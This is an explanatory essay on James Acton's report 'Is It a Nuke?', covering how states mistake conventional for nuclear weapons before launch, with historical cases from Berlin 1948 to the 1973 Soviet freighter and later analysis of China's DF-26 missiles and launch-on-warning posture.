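# James Acton's "Is It a Nuke?": mistaking nuclear and conventional weapons before launch

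## What does the report claim, and why does it look at weapons before launch?

Warhead ambiguity is the difficulty of telling whether a weapon carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It arises because many missiles and aircraft can deliver either kind, and because some nuclear weapons look much like conventional ones. In an early case, on July 15, 1948, three weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States announced that it was sending B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany. Washington called the deployment a training exercise but meant it as a threat. Press releases described the aircraft as "atomic-capable", and a New York Times article reminded readers that B-29s had dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But B-29s had to be modified to carry atomic bombs, and the ones sent to Europe had not been. If Moscow had known this, it might have thought the threat was a bluff.

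The episode opens James Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* (2020), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Acton is a physicist who co-directs its Nuclear Policy Program. The report is about the hours, days or weeks before anyone fires, and its main claim is that mistakes made in that period are probably more dangerous than those made in the minutes of flight. Readers often take the title to be a radar operator's question about a missile already on its way, an older and better-known worry that Acton deals with only in passing.

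### Terms, and where launch begins

A state that cannot tell whether a weapon is nuclear or conventional may be aware that it doesn't know, which is uncertainty, or it may hold a wrong belief, which Acton calls mischaracterization. A false positive is mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, as Soviet leaders would have done in 1948 if they had believed the B-29s carried atomic bombs. A false negative is the reverse. American intelligence made that mistake in 1962, when it spotted Soviet coastal-defense cruise missiles in Cuba but didn't realize that some were nuclear.

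The 1948 flight was intended as a nuclear signal, a visible move of nuclear forces meant to show an adversary that a state is willing to use them. Conversely, in 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers, which had lost their nuclear mission in 1994, near North Korea as a show of conventional strength, and North Korea denounced the flight as a "surprise nuclear strike drill". If North Korea meant what it said, this was a misinterpreted warning, in which a state mistakes conventional activity for a nuclear threat or preparation for nuclear use.

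Acton writes about inadvertent escalation, which is escalation caused by a misjudgment that nobody meant to create. The 1948 case doesn't strictly qualify, because Washington wanted Moscow to believe something false. Acton mostly sets such bluffs aside because, he argues, China, Russia and the United States now have mature arsenals and little reason to bluff.

Acton defines launch as the moment, after a decision to use a weapon, when the weapon is set in motion toward its target. A mobile missile generally launches when it leaves its launcher, so a missile that has been driven out of its garrison and hidden in a forest for two weeks is still in the pre-launch period. An aircraft launches at takeoff if its crew already has orders to attack, and otherwise when the order comes, so the bombers that crossed the Atlantic in 1948 never launched. An adversary watching on radar cannot see the order,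 so it may not be able to tell whether an aircraft is still in the pre-launch period.

### Which weapons cause the trouble

Acton uses the term "ambiguous delivery systems" for both dual-use weapons, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and have both available, and separate nuclear and conventional weapons that look alike. Many other authors say "dual-capable", but Acton avoids the word because many weapons could carry either kind of warhead, while only some have both missions.

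Aircraft are the oldest case. Every American, Russian and Chinese aircraft with a nuclear mission is dual-use, and the B-58, a bomber that the United States retired in 1970, seems to be the only nuclear-armed American aircraft that never had a conventional role. Acton's main example of look-alikes is China's DF-21, a medium-range missile that in 2020 came in two nuclear and two conventional versions. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the Federation of American Scientists' yearly estimate, that the longer-range, dual-use DF-26 appears to have completely replaced the DF-21 in the nuclear role. Analysts who once had to tell versions of the DF-21 apart now have to work out which kind of warhead a DF-26 carries, and there may be no outward difference. Mixing nuclear and conventional forces, or the systems that command and support them, is called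 entanglement.

Air-launched cruise missiles dominate the argument about weapons in flight, but they hardly matter before launch. An adversary can rarely observe them then, though it can observe the bombers that carry them. Acton mostly leaves out ships and submarines.

Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead over long distances are fairly new, because early missiles were too inaccurate for conventional warheads to be useful at long range. A 1961 American estimate put the typical miss of the Soviet SS-1B, an early short-range missile, at 900 meters. Acton calculates that one fired at a building the size of the Pentagon would have had about a 5 percent chance of a direct hit. Only a nuclear warhead is powerful enough to make up for a miss that large. Accuracy also worsens with range, so early in the Cold War observers could tell from range alone that any missile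 able to fly more than a few hundred kilometers was nuclear.

As guidance improved, long range became a less reliable sign of a nuclear warhead. By about 1984 the Soviet Union had a dual-use missile with a range of 900 kilometers, and it would probably have built longer-range ones without the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. China never joined and built many missiles in that range. The United States withdrew in 2019 over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which Washington describes as dual-use and able to fly well beyond 500 kilometers. With the treaty gone, Acton expected Russia to field ambiguous missiles of steadily longer range and thought China might go on to develop intercontinental ones. China has since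 overcome part of the technical barrier. The Pentagon now assesses a version of its DF-27, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, as a fielded intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, as the China specialist Andrew Erickson (2025) noted. This doesn't make the DF-27 dual-use, but it means that even intercontinental range no longer implies a nuclear warhead.

### The older argument, about missiles in flight

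Before 2020 nearly all the debate concerned one scenario, in which a state detects an incoming conventional weapon, mistakes it for a nuclear one and fires back before it lands. Under President George W. Bush, for example, the Pentagon wanted to replace the nuclear warheads on some Trident submarine-launched missiles with conventional ones, so that it could hit distant targets quickly. Congress declined to fund the plan, partly because Russia would have had no way to tell whether a Trident in flight was nuclear or conventional. A similar concern later arose about the Long-Range Standoff weapon, a new American nuclear cruise missile, because Russia might mistake a conventional cruise missile for it.

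Optimists reply that even if Russia mistook conventional missiles for nuclear ones, it would have no rational reason to hurry. A handful of warheads could not destroy its arsenal, so it could wait to see what explodes and retaliate afterward if necessary. Pessimists answer that Russia might read a few missiles as the start of a much larger attack, and that even a small chance of nuclear war is too much to accept for the sake of a conventional strike. The two sides disagree partly about how Russian leaders would reason under pressure and partly about how much risk is acceptable. Technical findings cannot settle the second question. Acton calls the debate "somewhat rancorous and ultimately static".

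There is little historical evidence of weapons being misidentified after launch. In 1995 Russia briefly concluded that a Norwegian research rocket was a nuclear-armed Trident. This is probably the closest recorded case to a false positive in flight, but Acton mentions it only in an endnote because it happened in peacetime, nobody has direct and detailed evidence of what Russian leaders thought, and Russia has since improved its warning system. The one probable case of a target misjudging a real weapon after launch is a false negative, in which the Japanese did not recognize the Hiroshima bomber as a nuclear threat. American B-29s had flown small high-altitude practice runs over Japan beforehand, partly so that the Japanese would grow used to them.

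Destination ambiguity is a separate problem: uncertainty about which country or area a weapon in flight is heading for. Acton discussed it in *Silver Bullet?*, a 2013 Carnegie report on fast long-range conventional weapons. A missile aimed at North Korea might pass close enough to Russia to alarm Moscow, and a glider that can turn in flight adds to the uncertainty because its early path does not determine its target. Even if Moscow knew what warhead the missile carried, it would not know where the missile was going. The 2020 report is not about this problem, although people often confuse the two.

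### Four cases and three reasons

Two kinds of mistake in two periods give Acton four cases.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive** (conventional taken for nuclear) | The state reacts to a nuclear threat that nobody made | The state fires nuclear weapons before the incoming weapon lands |
| **False negative** (nuclear taken for conventional) | The state misses a nuclear signal, or attacks forces without knowing they are nuclear | Little added danger, since the nuclear explosion itself drives what follows |

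Earlier debate focused almost entirely on the top right-hand cell. The only pre-launch danger to attract much attention was a false negative, in which the United States attacks Chinese missiles it believes are conventional but destroys nuclear ones, leaving Beijing afraid of losing the rest. Errors before and after launch are also linked, because a state that misidentifies a weapon on the ground will probably still misidentify it in flight.

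Acton's main argument for putting the pre-launch danger first is that leaders have more time and more options before launch. Once a weapon is in flight, they have minutes and can in effect either do nothing or order a nuclear response. (They could also try to shoot the weapon down, but local commanders would probably already have that authority.) Before launch, they may have weeks, and they can also take lesser steps such as threats, alerts and conventional strikes. Because those steps are less extreme than nuclear use, a government that has misidentified a weapon is more likely to take one.

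This is a claim about decision time, that is, about what leaders can do while they are mistaken, and it proves less than it may appear to. The chance that a weapon's ambiguity ends in nuclear war is roughly a product:

P(nuclear use) = P(mistake) × P(action, given the mistake) × P(nuclear use, given the action)

After launch, the last factor is one, because the only available action is a nuclear response, and the middle factor is probably tiny. Before launch, the middle factor is much larger, but the last is well below one, since most alerts and threats lead to nothing worse. Acton's point about time is a reason to think the middle factor is higher, but it doesn't settle the size of the last factor, which the comparison depends on.

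More time can also raise or lower the first factor. A government with two weeks can take another satellite picture or make a phone call, but it will also see more deployments, receive more half-reliable reports and have more chances to get something wrong. Acton shows that misjudgments have been fairly common before launch and almost unknown after it, which supports the argument. But he concedes that estimating the likelihood of escalation is extremely difficult, if not impossible, so the "probably" in the main claim is a real qualification.

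The argument from false negatives is simpler. If a state mistakes an incoming nuclear missile for a conventional one, it will learn the truth within minutes and will then be responding to a nuclear attack, so its earlier error makes almost no difference. Before launch, the same error can do harm by itself because war can still be avoided.

The last reason is that more countries can make the mistake before launch. Acton wrote that in 2020 only Russia and the United States had the equipment and procedures to order a nuclear response before incoming warheads exploded. A false positive in flight could therefore cause escalation only in a conflict involving one of them, and probably only in a conflict between the two. Misidentifying a bomber on patrol requires much less equipment. North Korea's air-defense radars are enough, so a conflict between India and Pakistan, or between North Korea and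 the United States, could escalate over weapons that nobody had fired.

### China and launch before impact

Acton added that China might be moving toward the same ability, and it has since made considerable progress. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) judges that China "probably made progress" in 2024 toward early warning counterstrike. This is the Chinese term for launch on warning, which means firing back after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. It adds that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably then confirm the detection. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, and it has likely loaded more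 than 100 new silos with missiles for this role.

It is less clear whether China would now use these means in that way. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for a Pentagon agency, Logan and Saunders (2025) found that China had all the elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning system (sensors, forces on alert, and a fast enough chain of command) but did not appear to have shifted its posture yet. A month later, in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) thought it "likely" that China was adopting a launch-on-warning posture and warned that this would raise the risk of misidentifying conventional strikes. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) could not confirm from commercial satellite images that the silos were loaded, though the Pentagon may well have better sources.

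Kristensen and colleagues believe that China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from the launchers. This is the strongest evidence against a standing Chinese practice of launch on warning, because a missile without a warhead cannot be used to respond to an attack that arrives in half an hour. They also doubt that Xi Jinping would hand warheads to the missile force in normal times after purging its leadership. They think the new silos and satellites may only be a way to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis.

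Beijing has not clarified the matter. Its November 2025 arms control paper mentions improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* says this does not confirm the American claim. A 2013 Chinese military textbook said that launching before impact was compatible with China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2019 the foreign ministry's head of arms control said it was not, according to Gorgoń (2026) in *Launch on warning*. In December 2026, Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) still attributes the claim of a launch-on-warning program to the Pentagon, and also reports Beijing's insistence that nothing fundamental has changed.

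So Acton's third reason is weaker than it was, at least for a war between the United States and China, but it still applies. The system China is building is designed to detect ballistic missiles, whereas much of what the United States would use in a conventional war is cruise missiles and air-dropped bombs. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that the Chinese military probably wants to detect those weapons for air defense, not to trigger nuclear retaliation.

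In a report to the April 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, China says that its forces stay at a moderate level of alert until the country comes under nuclear threat, when the Central Military Commission raises it. If China's leaders saw such a threat in American bombers that carried only conventional weapons, that pre-launch mistake could lead them to put warheads on their missiles, which would make it possible for China to launch before incoming weapons hit.

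## How could a state misjudge how a weapon is armed?

Before launch, intelligence analysts may misread incomplete evidence about how a weapon is armed. If they report that they can't tell, political and military leaders may assume that it is nuclear. Acton thinks analysts are probably as likely to mistake a nuclear weapon for a conventional one as the reverse, whereas leaders who assume the worst can only mistake conventional weapons for nuclear ones. A state could also deliberately mislead another, for instance by surrounding a conventional launcher with the communications and security equipment that usually accompanies a nuclear one.

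### How analysts go wrong

Sometimes analysts don't know whether a nuclear warhead exists for a weapon. Russia's SSC-5, a coastal-defense cruise missile, clearly has a conventional role, but in 2017 American intelligence was publicly unsure whether it also had a nuclear one. Evidence is scarce because states have not tested missiles or aircraft with live nuclear warheads for decades. Chinese, Russian and American dual-use weapons also don't normally carry nuclear warheads in peacetime, and the warheads are often stored at separate sites. To find out whether a warhead exists, an intelligence agency might have to observe specialized troops practicing with dummy warheads, and states work hard to keep these exercises secret.

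Such estimates also change. In 2020 Acton listed China's DF-17, a missile that carries a hypersonic glider, as possibly dual-use. The Pentagon wrote in 2022 that it might carry nuclear warheads, but in later reports the Pentagon describes it only as a conventional weapon. Kristensen and colleagues now leave it out of their count of Chinese nuclear forces because nobody has substantiated the earlier claim.

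Even when analysts know which versions of a weapon are nuclear, they may not know which version they are looking at. In 1978, American reconnaissance flights over Cuba photographed MiG-23s supplied by the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union widely exported a conventional version, which the United States called the MiG-23F. It also had a version with a nuclear role, the MiG-23D, which only Soviet forces flew at the time. The two versions differed in engine parts and in the fittings that hold weapons, but aerial photographs could not show these differences.

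A committee that included Defense Secretary Harold Brown and National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski considered the question. The committee concluded that either version would break a 1962 Soviet promise to keep offensive weapons out of Cuba, but that the MiG-23D would be an additional problem because it could carry nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador two days later. In February 1979 Cuba, probably on Soviet instructions, published high-quality photographs of the planes in its armed forces' magazine, and the CIA concluded that the planes were "clearly" the conventional version.

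In this case, American officials knew they were uncertain. They could also wait three months for an answer, which they got because the other side chose to help. In a crisis, they might need an answer within hours or days, from an opponent with less reason to provide it.

Recognizing the exact model of a dual-use weapon doesn't show whether it is carrying a nuclear or a conventional warhead. To conclude that it is nuclear-armed, analysts generally have to establish that a nuclear warhead is on the weapon. Finding one in a nearby bunker isn't enough unless they also know that there are no conventional warheads to load instead. Warheads are small and easy to move in secret, and satellite pictures don't show what is inside a closed canister, no matter how quickly people or software can sort them.

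Acton uses the example of Kaliningrad, the Russian enclave between Poland and Lithuania, where Russia bases dual-use aircraft, short-range ballistic missiles and coastal-defense cruise missiles. Since the early 2000s, senior officials in NATO countries have claimed that Russia also keeps nuclear weapons there, often without making clear whether they meant warheads or only missiles that could carry them. Satellite images show that Russia has renovated a site with partly buried bunkers behind triple fencing. The site looks suitable for nuclear warheads, but Russia may only want to be able to bring them in quickly. In 2015 Moscow stated that all its non-strategic nuclear weapons were in central depots. NATO governments may have better evidence than the public does, but even if they are sure that Kaliningrad has no warheads today, they could lose that certainty once Russian forces began to move.

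Analysts can also identify one version of a weapon correctly and then wrongly assume that all the others are the same. Shortly before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union sent Cuba two types of cruise missile for coastal defense and for attacking the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The SSC-2B was conventional and the SSC-2A was nuclear, and about eighty nuclear warheads came with them. Both missiles derived from the same air-launched weapon and had nearly identical airframes, although their launchers and guidance differed somewhat. American U-2 spy planes photographed SSC-2Bs ready for use at four sites, and analysts identified them correctly. The SSC-2As were still in crates, so analysts had no detailed pictures of them and took them for more SSC-2Bs. The United States missed all the nuclear warheads, and its military planned an invasion of the island without allowing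 for them.

Acton gives two psychological reasons why a state might not correct such an error even as new evidence arrives. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as fitting what one already believes. In 1962 American analysts did not expect Moscow to ship ballistic missiles to Cuba, and they ignored reports of two Soviet freighters with unusually large hatches that were riding high in the water, which suggested a bulky, light cargo. The other is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure or fact one meets. Early American estimates greatly exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union could build. Analysts produced each new estimate by revising the last, so belief in a "missile gap" persisted long after the evidence contradicted it.

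The missile gap has other possible explanations. Lawrence Freedman, whose history of the estimates Acton relies on, called the effect a bureaucratic tendency. The Air Force, which held on to the high figures longest, also had its own missile programs to defend. Acton also does not show that either bias affected the judgment about the SSC-2As. While those missiles stayed in their crates, analysts had little contrary evidence to ignore. The biases better explain why a mistake might last than why anyone made it.

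### Why war makes it harder

Surveillance has improved greatly since 1962, but it has to work in a crisis or a war, when each side would be trying to defeat the other's. In peacetime, a few rules make mistakes unlikely. Since 1968, the United States has had a policy of not flying live nuclear weapons on combat aircraft outside a crisis or conflict, and Russia reportedly has a similar policy. Other countries can believe that these rules are followed because the rules also prevent accidents, which gives each state its own reason to keep them.

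In a crisis, crews might start loading nuclear warheads, so that aircraft and missiles of the same type would be operating side by side with different weapons. The United States does not separate its dual-use aircraft by role, and Russia seems to separate few of its aircraft or missiles. Escort vehicles might offer some clues, but the most reliable method would be to track each launcher or aircraft continuously from the moment it received its warhead. Even a short gap can defeat this, since a different launcher may emerge from the trees where the first one disappeared. Russian camouflage and inflatable decoys therefore need to work only some of the time. Observers can also lose track of aircraft because of stealth or the curvature of the Earth.

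Each side would also have a strong military reason to attack the other's satellites and other surveillance systems, because conventional forces depend on them. Acton expects China to attack American surveillance. Such attacks would make it harder to tell which weapons were nuclear, even if that was not the aim. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a leaked 2004 textbook for China's missile force, describes moving missiles at night, under cloud cover or during the "blind intervals" of enemy surveillance, and using a small force to draw attention away from a larger one.

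### How far apart are China's missiles?

When Acton wrote, China seemed to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades. This gave some protection against such confusion, because an analyst who knew a launcher's brigade also knew whether its missile was nuclear or conventional. In a crisis, however, two brigades with different versions of the same missile might disperse into the same countryside, where their launchers could be mistaken for each other.

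To estimate how close they would have to be, Acton borrowed a figure from the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which limited deployment areas for Soviet mobile intercontinental missiles to 125,000 square kilometers. A circle of that area has a radius of

r = √(125,000 km² ÷ π) ≈ 200 km

If two brigades each roam up to 200 kilometers from their garrisons, their launchers can mix when the garrisons are less than 400 kilometers apart. In 2020 only one pair that close seemed likely to include both a nuclear and a conventional brigade. The 611 and 612 brigades in eastern China were almost 200 kilometers apart, and one may have had nuclear DF-21s and the other conventional ones. Other pairs of nuclear and conventional brigades were many hundreds, and more often thousands, of kilometers apart.

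All this assumes that Chinese missiles would stay within about 200 kilometers of home. Acton reasons that Moscow would not have accepted the treaty limit if it had planned to send its missiles much farther. That is sensible, but a Soviet limit on intercontinental missiles is weak evidence about Chinese medium-range ones, which may have to move to bring a target within reach. Acton has doubts too, because Chinese units travel much farther than 200 kilometers for exercises and the 2004 textbook describes moving conventional missiles between theaters in wartime. A Chinese plan to keep the two kinds apart would reduce confusion only if the United States knew about it. And if American analysts also confused different missiles, such as the conventional DF-15 and the nuclear DF-21, many more brigades would be close enough to mix.

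The two brigades he identified have since changed missiles. Kristensen's team reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that the 611 Brigade has the DF-26, while the 612 Brigade has either the DF-31AG, an intercontinental missile, or the DF-27. The original worry about those two brigades no longer applies, but the DF-26 raises a harder one.

### From the DF-21 to the DF-26

American analysts should have had little difficulty telling the best-known versions of China's DF-21 missile apart. The nuclear DF-21A travels on a two-piece tractor-trailer in a flat-topped canister, while the conventional DF-21C and DF-21D have a one-piece vehicle and a canister with a long nose. Satellite images show these differences if surveillance is working normally and China isn't disguising the launchers. Acton could not judge whether another nuclear version, the CSS-5 Mod 6, was as easy to identify,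 because its design was not public.

Crews can switch the warhead on China's DF-26 missile between nuclear and conventional. A 2024 report by the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency, as The Washington Times described it, included a photograph of a hinged door through which crews can load either kind, a feature the agency called "unique among China's nuclear capable systems". Pollack and LaFoy, in *China's DF-26*, pointed out that the missile also lacked the public sub-designations that distinguish nuclear from conventional versions of other Chinese missiles. The Diplomat (2020) reported that they also found the launcher's layout seemed intended to make such a swap physically possible.

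Some analysts have suggested that crews can switch a DF-26 between nuclear and conventional warheads even when the missile is on its launcher. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because nuclear missions need special hardware, software and personnel that not every unit will have. China may also have separate versions of the missile. The Pentagon lists three. In September 2025 China paraded a conventional version, the DF-26D, which was the first DF-26 it had shown with a letter suffix. If the letters follow the pattern of the DF-21, there is also a nuclear DF-26A. Analysts might then learn to tell at least some DF-26s apart by their appearance, as they did with the DF-21.

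China could still reduce the confusion by giving each DF-26 brigade only one role. In 2020 Acton could not tell whether it was doing this or giving single brigades both roles, which would make better use of a swappable warhead and might save money. Singer and Ma argued in *China's ambiguous missile strategy is risky* that Chinese statements and reports pointed to mixing within single brigades. Kristensen and colleagues now say that the 646 Brigade at Korla, in China's far west, reportedly has both roles, and they call it the first confirmed case. But their source is a 2022 study by the same Ma Xiu, so it does not independently confirm the earlier argument.

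Their estimates suggest that Korla may not be the only brigade with both nuclear and conventional missions. They estimate that China has about 300 DF-26 launchers in eight brigades but perhaps only 100 nuclear warheads for them, which would fully arm fewer than three brigades. Yet the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists every DF-26 brigade as having a nuclear role. If both are right, most of those brigades must have conventional missions too. But the list is uncertain in places, and a brigade may be marked as nuclear simply because its missile can carry a nuclear warhead. The public evidence that Korla has both missions is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that China generally combines them in one brigade is weak.

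Separate brigades would not necessarily solve the problem either. The list's coordinates put the 611 Brigade and the 618, which probably also has the DF-26, about 310 kilometers apart, close enough for their launchers to mix under Acton's test. In The China Story's *China's Missile Forces*, David Logan, who studies those forces, calls China's ground-based missiles "moderately entangled." He writes that nuclear and conventional units seem to have separate chains of command, but mobile launchers may deploy far from their garrisons and close to other brigades.

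Analysts would still have some clues. Each of China's regional missile bases has a special unit to store and move nuclear warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and a DF-26 met by one of that unit's vehicles would very probably be nuclear. Nathan McQuarrie, in *Why China Has Not Acted on Western Warnings* (2025), thinks nuclear DF-26s would probably have different support vehicles from conventional ones. But he says China's efforts to hide its launchers in wartime could easily lead American analysts to confuse the two. Crews may also attach the warheads inside tunnels, out of satellites' view.

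### Why leaders assume the worst

Leaders who receive an inconclusive report could in principle estimate the odds that a weapon is nuclear, or look for a course of action that would be acceptable either way, but Acton finds few precedents for this. Analysts may play down their doubts because they fear leaders won't welcome them. Leaders need to simplify a crisis to manage it, and most people prefer a definite answer to a probability. It can also be reasonable to assume a weapon is nuclear, because mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one may do far more harm than the opposite mistake. Negativity bias, the tendency to give bad possibilities more weight than they deserve, may then push leaders further toward that assumption than a sober calculation would.

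Acton's evidence comes mainly from ExComm, the group that advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. American intelligence never detected a nuclear warhead in Cuba before or during the crisis, and had little confidence that it would have detected any that were there. The assumption that warheads were available for the SS-4 and SS-5 ballistic missiles was well founded, because the CIA had concluded that the Soviet Union deployed those missiles only with nuclear warheads.

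ExComm members then extended the assumption to aircraft. The IL-28 bomber could carry nuclear or conventional bombs, and nobody had direct evidence of which kind the ones in Cuba had. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still opposed attacking the missiles alone, arguing that the aircraft could do similar damage to the United States.

There was even less reason to suspect that the MiG-21 fighter carried nuclear bombs. Analysts were not certain that it had any nuclear role, and they thought a nuclear bomb would severely limit its range. Six weeks before the crisis, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had called a nuclear-armed MiG-21 "not a likely configuration". But on October 16, the first day of the crisis, McNamara argued that if the missiles had nuclear warheads, "you must assume" that the aircraft did too, and Taylor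 agreed.

Kennedy thought the MiG-21s probably had conventional bombs, because the Soviets would hardly "permit nuclear war to begin under that sort of half-assed way". He was right about the MiG-21s, although the worst-case assumption about the IL-28s was correct. Acton thinks military planners probably followed McNamara and Taylor anyway. But he says in an endnote that Bundy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk approved when Kennedy repeated the argument later that day. The president and two senior advisers therefore doubted the worst case, while the two men most responsible for military planning insisted on it. This is better evidence that military planners habitually assume the worst than that leaders in general do.

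In the same crisis, analysts also made the opposite error by assessing the cruise missiles as conventional, so ExComm did not assume the worst about them. Leaders can be cautious about a weapon only if they know there is doubt about how it is armed. In 1978, under much less pressure, Brown and Brzezinski's committee considered it possible that the nuclear version of the MiG-23 was in Cuba but did not assume that it was.

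One well-documented American crisis and general findings from psychology make it plausible that leaders under pressure will often assume a weapon is nuclear when they are unsure. This evidence only weakly supports Acton's stronger conclusion that mischaracterization is significantly more likely than uncertainty, and it is a poor basis for predicting how Chinese or Russian leaders would behave.

Any state would find it hard to decide whether to treat DF-26 launchers as nuclear or conventional. With perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for 300 launchers, at most about a third of the launchers could have a nuclear missile ready at one time. An American president who treated every launcher as nuclear would be wrong about most of them. By a simple calculation of expected harm, that would still be the better assumption if missing a nuclear missile were more than twice as bad as a false alarm. But a naval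 commander whose ships were under attack from conventional DF-26s would have a reason to believe the launchers were conventional, because conventional launchers are much safer to bomb.

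## How could such a mistake lead to nuclear use, and is the danger real?

A president who knows that a DF-26 launcher might be nuclear has a reason to hesitate before bombing it. Acton therefore worries little about uncertainty that leaders acknowledge, and thinks it may even make deliberate escalation less likely. Psychologists have found that people tend to avoid bets with unknown odds. Many will accept a smaller prize to draw from an urn they know is half red balls and half black rather than from one with an unknown mix. Leaders who cannot estimate the odds that a missile is nuclear may likewise be slower to attack it than leaders whose analysts have given them a figure. But the effect could disappear if the alternatives to attacking, such as relying on missile defense, were just as hard to judge.

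Leaders who are confident and wrong have no such reason to hesitate. They may misjudge whether an adversary is willing to use nuclear weapons, or what weapons it has.

### Misreading what an adversary intends

Suppose the United States, in a conventional war with Russia, sends nuclear-armed bombers toward the fighting as a threat. Russia has watched the same type of bomber drop conventional bombs for weeks and assumes these bombers are carrying conventional bombs too. The United States sees no change in Russian behavior, concludes that Russia has ignored the threat, and launches a nuclear attack. If Russia would have backed down had it recognized the threat, the attack was avoidable.

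The United States could keep some bombers out of the conventional war, so that moving them would signal that it might use nuclear weapons. But its heavy bombers are based in Louisiana, Missouri and North Dakota, and Russia would have to notice the movement while fighting a war and perhaps after losing satellites. The Air Force might also need the reserved bombers to replace ones that Russia had shot down, and Russia could then mistake a conventional raid for a nuclear one.

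Governments have missed nuclear signals even without any confusion over warheads. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–1959, the Soviet Union moved nuclear-armed SS-3 missiles into East Germany to pressure the United States, but President Eisenhower and his senior advisers probably never knew. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was making unusually clear nuclear threats at the time but didn't mention the missiles. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, which Acton interprets as an attempt to frighten Moscow and Hanoi into a settlement in Vietnam. Nixon sent no message explaining the alert, and the Soviet Union, then in a border conflict with China, may have taken it as a warning not to attack the Chinese.

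The 1969 case is weak evidence because nobody has established what message the alert was meant to send, which makes it hard to be sure that Moscow misread it. According to FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not give a definitive account of the alert. And in neither case did the side that sent the signal escalate because it thought the other had ignored it. It is reasonable to expect that ambiguous weapons would cause leaders to miss more signals, but Acton has no historical example of a missed signal leading the sender to escalate.

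The opposite mistake is to see a nuclear threat in conventional activity. Acton thinks a state that does this is more likely to take countermeasures than to reduce the danger by becoming more cautious. If China mistook conventionally armed American bombers for nuclear ones, for instance, it might disperse its nuclear missiles, threaten retaliation, or attack the bombers and the systems that control them. The United States, believing the war was purely conventional, would see these steps as unprovoked or as preparations for a nuclear attack. It might then raise the readiness of its own nuclear forces, which would seem to confirm China's fears. In the extreme case, China might use a few nuclear weapons first, to frighten the United States into stopping or to destroy the bombers. The United States would struggle to prevent any of this because it wouldn't know that China had made a mistake.

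Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. The Soviet Union probably raised its readiness, or prepared to, after American nuclear alerts in 1960, 1962 and 1973. China put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1969 after Soviet threats. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at some bases when two Soviet missile submarines approached its coast. Most of these states were reacting to real nuclear activity, but Acton points out that a state reacting to an imagined threat would behave the same way, since it would not know the difference. None of these episodes led to nuclear use, and many did not come close.

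### The freighter and the alert of October 1973

Acton's main example of a false positive that led to a nuclear alert comes from the last days of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. He first made the argument in a 2019 article with Blanchette, *The United States’ Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Dangerously Entangled*.

The Soviet freighter Mezhdurechensk delivered military equipment to Alexandria, Egypt, on October 15, returned to the Black Sea, and apparently left again on October 21 after a quick turnaround. As it passed through the Turkish straits the next day, an American sensor picked up what seemed to be radiation. Egypt already had Soviet Scuds, short-range missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and some American officials wondered whether the ship was bringing nuclear warheads for them.

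A ceasefire was supposed to begin on October 22, but Israel kept advancing and threatened to trap an Egyptian army. On October 24 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Nixon a message threatening to intervene alone if Israel didn't stop. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, called a meeting of senior officials that night. They put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, a heightened state of readiness, without Nixon's direct participation. The freighter was in Alexandria by the next day.

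On October 26 the CIA told Nixon that the ship was "probably" carrying nuclear warheads. Four days later, in *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt?* (1973), CIA analysts said only that there was "at least" a possibility that Moscow had sent nuclear weapons to the region. The ship had no history of carrying them. Moscow did not give even its Warsaw Pact allies access to nuclear weapons, and the only place farther afield it was known to have sent them was Cuba. It was also hard to see why the Soviet Union would put warheads on an unescorted merchant ship, in a war zone where it had already lost ships, when it could have flown them in more quickly and safely.

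In the same memorandum, however, CIA analysts wrote that the discovery of Scud equipment near Cairo made the evidence more serious, because a Scud with a conventional warhead was too inaccurate to be much use against military targets. The agency had reasoned similarly about the ballistic missiles in Cuba, and had been right. The analysts concluded that the evidence did not yet make a strong case.

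Later evidence weakened the case. The historian Jeffrey Richelson found that the detector had often registered radiation that wasn't there in tests. Russian officials disclosed the 1962 cruise missile warheads within months of the Soviet collapse, but no Soviet or Russian evidence of a shipment to Egypt has appeared in the decades since 1973. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet official who wrote a memoir of the crisis, denied that the Politburo had even discussed sending such weapons. Acton's conclusion that the ship probably carried no warheads is well supported.

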